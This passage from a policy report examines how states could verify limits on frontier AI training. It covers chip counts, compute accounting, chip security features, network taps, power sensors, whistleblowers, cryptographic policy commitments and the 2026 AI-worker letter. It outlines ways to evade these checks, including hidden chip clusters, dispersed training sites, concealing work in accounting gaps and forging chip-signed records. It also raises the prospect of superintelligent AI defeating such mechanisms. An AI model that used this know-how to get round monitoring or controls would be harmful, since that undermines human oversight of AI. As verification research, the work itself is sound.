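| 20,000 declared chips at 100% | 15.6 × 10^25 | Yes |

The table also shows that underestimating the chips' speed by ten percentage points would have the same effect as missing 5,000 chips. A cautious inspector would assume full speed, but then could not clear the state by arithmetic alone. Even at 40% of full speed, the declared chips would pass the limit after about 101 days, so counting them once is not enough.

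Inspectors would therefore need to know what the chips had been doing. In "compute accounting", an operator lists its jobs, inspectors verify them, and the operator shows that too little computing time is left over for a forbidden run. The totals may not match even if the operator is honest. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a run declared as 10^25 operations in which the chips perform 1.5 × 10^25 because they repeat some calculations to save memory. A dishonest operator could try to hide other work in that gap.

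By Epoch AI's estimate, 5,000 chips is only about one in 4,000 of the world's frontier chips, so the count would have to be extremely thorough to rule out a cluster of that size. Such a cluster would matter much less under a rule that covered only the very largest projects. Baker and colleagues suggest that a threshold of hundreds of thousands of chips might be practical, since the leading developers were already near that scale in early 2025.

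A stricter agreement would need a more complete count. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, drafted an agreement in which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt dangerous advances in AI by restricting the scale of training. Under such a halt, a fairly small hidden project could overtake everyone who complied.

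### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle check a whole agreement by itself. If one layer failed, the others might still detect cheating. They do not estimate how many years each layer would take to build, but Scher and Thiergart, also at MIRI, did so in late 2024 for the same or similar mechanisms.

| Layer | What it could detect | What it might expose | Maturity | Estimated time to build |
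|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | False claims about which model, code or data a chip used | Models and code, if someone breaks the chip's security | Basic versions exist but are probably not secure against a state | 2 to 5 years |
| Taps on the links between chips | Data traffic that does not fit the declared work | Models and code, if the tap or the computer analyzing its data leaks | Early pilots | 1 to 5 years for similar devices |
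| Power and other sensors, with repeats of declared work | Extra work, or results that the declared work would not produce | Detailed records of training | Important technical problems remain | 1 to 5 years |
| Whistleblower programs | Any breach that an employee knows about | Trade secrets, and the whistleblower's identity | Ready to set up | Under 1 year |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent accounts of the work | Trade secrets | Ready to set up | Under 1 year |
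| National intelligence | Hidden sites, purchases and projects | Intelligence sources, if a state publishes its evidence | In use | None for existing methods |

The chip features would create a signed digital record of which model, code and data produced a result. Outsiders could trust the record only if the chip ran approved system software and nobody had extracted its secret signing key. Some chips also offer Confidential Computing, which lets two parties feed secret data into an agreed program without seeing each other's. The UK AI Security Institute has used the technology in a pilot safety evaluation with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined.

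Governments probably could not rely on today's chips to withstand an attack by another state. Baker and colleagues note that a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module in 2020. If AI chips turned out to have a hardware flaw, replacing 4 million of them at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Engineers could also design chips that stop working unless an inspectorate regularly renews their license. This would help enforce an agreement, but a foreign government that gained control of the licenses could shut down another country's AI industry. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

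Taps and sensors avoid some of these problems because they are separate from the AI chips. A tap copies a random sample of the data passing between chips, and a secure computer checks whether the sample fits the declared job. A sensor measures something such as power use. If the chips draw more power than the declared work needs, they may also be doing other work. To keep errors small, inspectors might need one device for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions.

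Inspectors could also repeat part of a model's training. The company would save copies of the model at intervals. The inspectors would choose a stretch between two copies, rerun it with the same code and data, and check whether they got nearly the same result. They would do this on a small "trusted cluster" whose chips they had supplied and secured, while the company's government controlled the building and limited what information could leave it. Harack and colleagues propose a similar combination of simple monitoring devices in ordinary data centers and a separate data center that both sides have verified.

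The layers that rely on people are the most readily available, and large AI projects employ many potential witnesses. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. Inspectors could ask employees in confidence whether parts of their employer's declaration were true. But a large staff does not guarantee a quick leak, as the Biopreparat case showed. AI may also reduce the number of people a project needs, though people would still have to build and maintain the data centers.

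### Checks that need little new technology

Governments could start with simpler measures. Scher and Thiergart thought that a registry of chip owners and locations, inspections to count the chips, and cameras to detect their removal would each take less than a year or two, given enough political support. These measures reveal less than examining a company's code would, but they show only where the chips are.

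Inspectors could learn more if operators limited the connections between chips. Large training runs need thousands of chips to exchange enormous amounts of data, while a finished model can answer text questions on a much smaller group. An operator could divide its chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to everything outside it. Inspectors could then check the cables and install cameras without reading any code. Scher and Thiergart rated this as highly feasible within a year. However, the limit could interfere with legitimate services that handle images or video, and new training methods that need less communication could make it ineffective.

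The proposals describe a tradeoff in which inspectors need more access when the technology is less developed. If secure devices aren't ready, human inspectors can read the code instead, but the state has to trust them with some of its most valuable secrets. A government that wants an agreement soon will therefore have to reveal more than one that can wait for the devices.

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) divides verification into three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. Judging by their names, the first relies on people such as inspectors and auditors, the second on technical evidence that a computation happened as claimed, and the third on features of chips and data centers. If so, two governments could begin with oversight while engineers developed the other two. The team includes Chinese and Western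 researchers, which matters because each government would have to trust the other's contribution to the tools. The researchers caution that finding arrangements acceptable to both countries will take more research and testing.

### Publishing a code for a secret policy

Cryptography can also help with the policy text itself. A government could make a cryptographic commitment by publishing a code that fixes the text of a secret policy today without revealing it. It would do this as follows:

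1. Officials add a long random string of characters to the policy.
2. They run both through a public mathematical procedure called a hash function, which turns a document of any length into a short code, typically 64 letters and digits.
3. They publish the code with the policy's title and date, and keep the text and the random string secret.
4. Years later, they release the text and the string. Anyone can run the same procedure and see whether the result matches the published code.

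Changing a single comma would produce a completely different code, and with a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same code. The random string prevents guessing. Without it, if the secret were "yes" or "no", anyone could calculate the codes for both words and see which matched.

A match proves that the text has not changed since the government published the code. It doesn't prove that the policy is good, that a minister brought it into force or that anyone obeys it. A government could publish codes for a strict policy and a lax one, then reveal whichever suited it. Other states should therefore insist on a numbered public list with only one code for each policy, and a new code for each revision.

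If the US had published such a code for its 2013 drone strike rules, readers could have confirmed in 2016 that the released guidance was the text Obama had approved. The code would not have revealed the separate addendum on Pakistan. It also would not have matched a redacted copy, because removing a sentence changes the code. Officials could allow for redactions by calculating a separate code for each paragraph, with its own random string. Readers could then check every released paragraph and see how many were missing.

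Paragraph codes would also let a government reveal one paragraph early. Country B in the scoring example could publish the paragraph it needed to qualify for health data and prove that it had been in the policy from the start. An unpublished paragraph might still contain an exception.

If the host government let a panel of confidential reviewers calculate the code for the document they read, they could also confirm that it was the one on the public list. The government could not then show them a strict text and later claim that a different one had been the official policy.

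Inspectors could use the same method on AI models. A hash of a model's weights, recorded during a safety test, would show whether the company later released exactly the same model. Even a tiny update would change the hash, so Scher and Thiergart suggest secure records of each change for when the two versions differ slightly.

### What the cryptographic discoveries of 2026 imply

AI found weaknesses in cryptography in 2026, which is a reason to be careful with codes that must last for decades. In July, Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that one of its models, working with a researcher, had effectively halved the key strength of HAWK, a proposed US standard for digital signatures. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI said that they had restricted access to other findings and that these posed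 no immediate threat to the public.

The attack on HAWK does not break policy codes, because they rely on hash functions and HAWK is a method for signing messages. Similar discoveries would matter more for AI chips that sign records of their own work, since someone who broke the signature method could forge those records. It is unclear whether any of the unpublished findings affect hash functions.

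If a government secretly knew how to make two texts produce the same code, it could prepare a strict policy and a lax one together and decide later which to reveal. To reduce this risk, it could publish codes from two unrelated hash functions, so that a forger would have to defeat both. It could also add a code from a newer function every few years, while the old ones were still secure, and leave a sealed copy of the policy with a neutral institution. The secrecy of the text is at less risk, because a 64-character code cannot contain a 20-page policy. At worst, a flaw might help someone test guesses about the text, but adding a sufficiently long random string to the text before hashing makes that very hard.

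### Dispersed training and better algorithms

A state might spread a forbidden training run over many small sites. Scher and Thiergart consider a run that needs 100,000 chips, divided among 20 data centers with 5,000 each. They think a state could afford this even if it cost 30% more than a single site. Each site would use about as much electricity as 5,500 American homes, which is probably too little to stand out. They propose tracking the chips instead of searching for buildings, because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones. This is a good approach for future chips, but it does not locate the millions that companies have already sold.

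Better algorithms are a harder problem because they weaken any fixed limit. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that needed 10,000 chips in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 in 2024. In the earlier example, the 5,000 hidden chips would take 360 days to match what the 20,000 declared chips could do in 90. A year later, the hidden chips could produce an equally capable model in about 120 days.

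Governments could lower the limit regularly, but they would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers, which would be very intrusive. Baker and colleagues therefore expect verification only to delay the spread of a given ability, giving governments time to understand the newest models and prepare defenses before many others can build the same thing. This is a reasonable reply if governments use the time well, but a verified limit should have an expiry date or a schedule for revising it.

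Scher and Thiergart also warn that none of their mechanisms is likely to withstand superintelligent AI, which might find new ways to make chips or break codes. Governments would have to replace the mechanisms as AI improved, and equipment built into chips would be the slowest to replace.

### Military sites and spying

Militaries are unlikely to want foreign inspectors near their secret computers. Scher and Thiergart recommend building AI data centers away from military bases so that inspectors can visit the data centers without seeing the bases. This would help with commercial projects, but a government that wants to train its own military models may refuse.

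Inspectors could still count the chips that enter a closed site, much as American inspectors stood outside the Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk. If 3,000 of the chips in the earlier example went in, they could perform at most 2.3 × 10^25 operations in 90 days. Other states could add that figure to their estimate of how much computing the country might have done, without learning anything about the site's purpose. The method would fail if the state could bring in chips unseen.

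Weapons are a more basic problem. The software in a drone may need so little computing that a limit on large training runs would not cover it. Harack and colleagues also expect severe political obstacles to detailed rules on AI in mobile military devices. The proposals therefore offer little help in verifying NSPM-11's promise of human control or the US-Chinese pledge on nuclear weapons.

The other objection is that inspections would help rivals spy. The same tradeoff between transparency and security limited nuclear inspections. A sensor could contain a hidden transmitter, and an inspector could memorize a valuable method. To guard against hidden transmitters, both sides could agree on a simple public design for the sensors, then take apart a random sample. Inspectors who had seen code could live on site for a time with limited contact with home. Scher and Thiergart note that if AI were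 advancing quickly, what the inspectors had learned might be obsolete within months or a couple of years.

A list of data centers could also help an enemy choose targets. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite the same danger. That precedent is encouraging, but each could already find most of the other's bases by satellite, so they gave away less than a government would by revealing an inconspicuous AI site.

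### When a check finds something suspicious

An unexplained rise in power use might come from a broken sensor, a company's secret project or a government's breach of the agreement. Baker and colleagues recommend first asking for clarification, then conducting a focused investigation and, if necessary, temporarily pausing the chips involved. They also suggest requiring governments to report breaches by companies on their territory. If a government reported a breach promptly, it would be less likely to have been behind it. Failing to report an obvious breach would make a government look complicit.

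This would make the US-Chinese incident channel more useful. If both governments had agreed on a limit for training runs, each could ask about a specific breach and check the reply against measurements.

### The July 2026 request for tools

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to help make such checks possible. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signers included senior executives. The think tank IFP later put the number of signers at over 1,300. In the statement, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the employees warn that AI may soon accelerate its own development beyond people's ability to understand or control it. They ask the government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of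 automated AI development".

The employees asked for the option to slow down but did not promise that their companies would do so. Other states should not treat the statement as a commitment by the companies or the US government. It is still useful evidence that many people who build these systems think the tools are missing, especially as it says that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

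IFP recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures, and that national AI institutes work together on verification technology. It also notes that the letter describes AI companies as close to fully automating their own research. If that is right, governments may need verification tools before those that take longer to develop are ready, and whistleblower programs could become less effective as companies need fewer researchers.

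The field began with little funding. Baker and colleagues found that most of the technical problems they listed were receiving little or no work in early 2025. They mention $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one family of devices that could monitor or restrict AI chips, enough to buy about 140 chips at $30,000 each.

Some of the tools have since reached the pilot stage. Amodo is testing network taps and methods for rerunning declared work on a rack of Nvidia chips. It also describes a trial by the startup Lucid Computing, in which a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes its results, including failures. Amodo sells engineering in this field, so its optimism deserves some caution. Lucid's trial results should be better evidence, because the people attacking the system control the test plan. But a single rack is much smaller than a national network of data centers,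 and a government trying to hide a breach could spend much more than a test team on defeating the checks.
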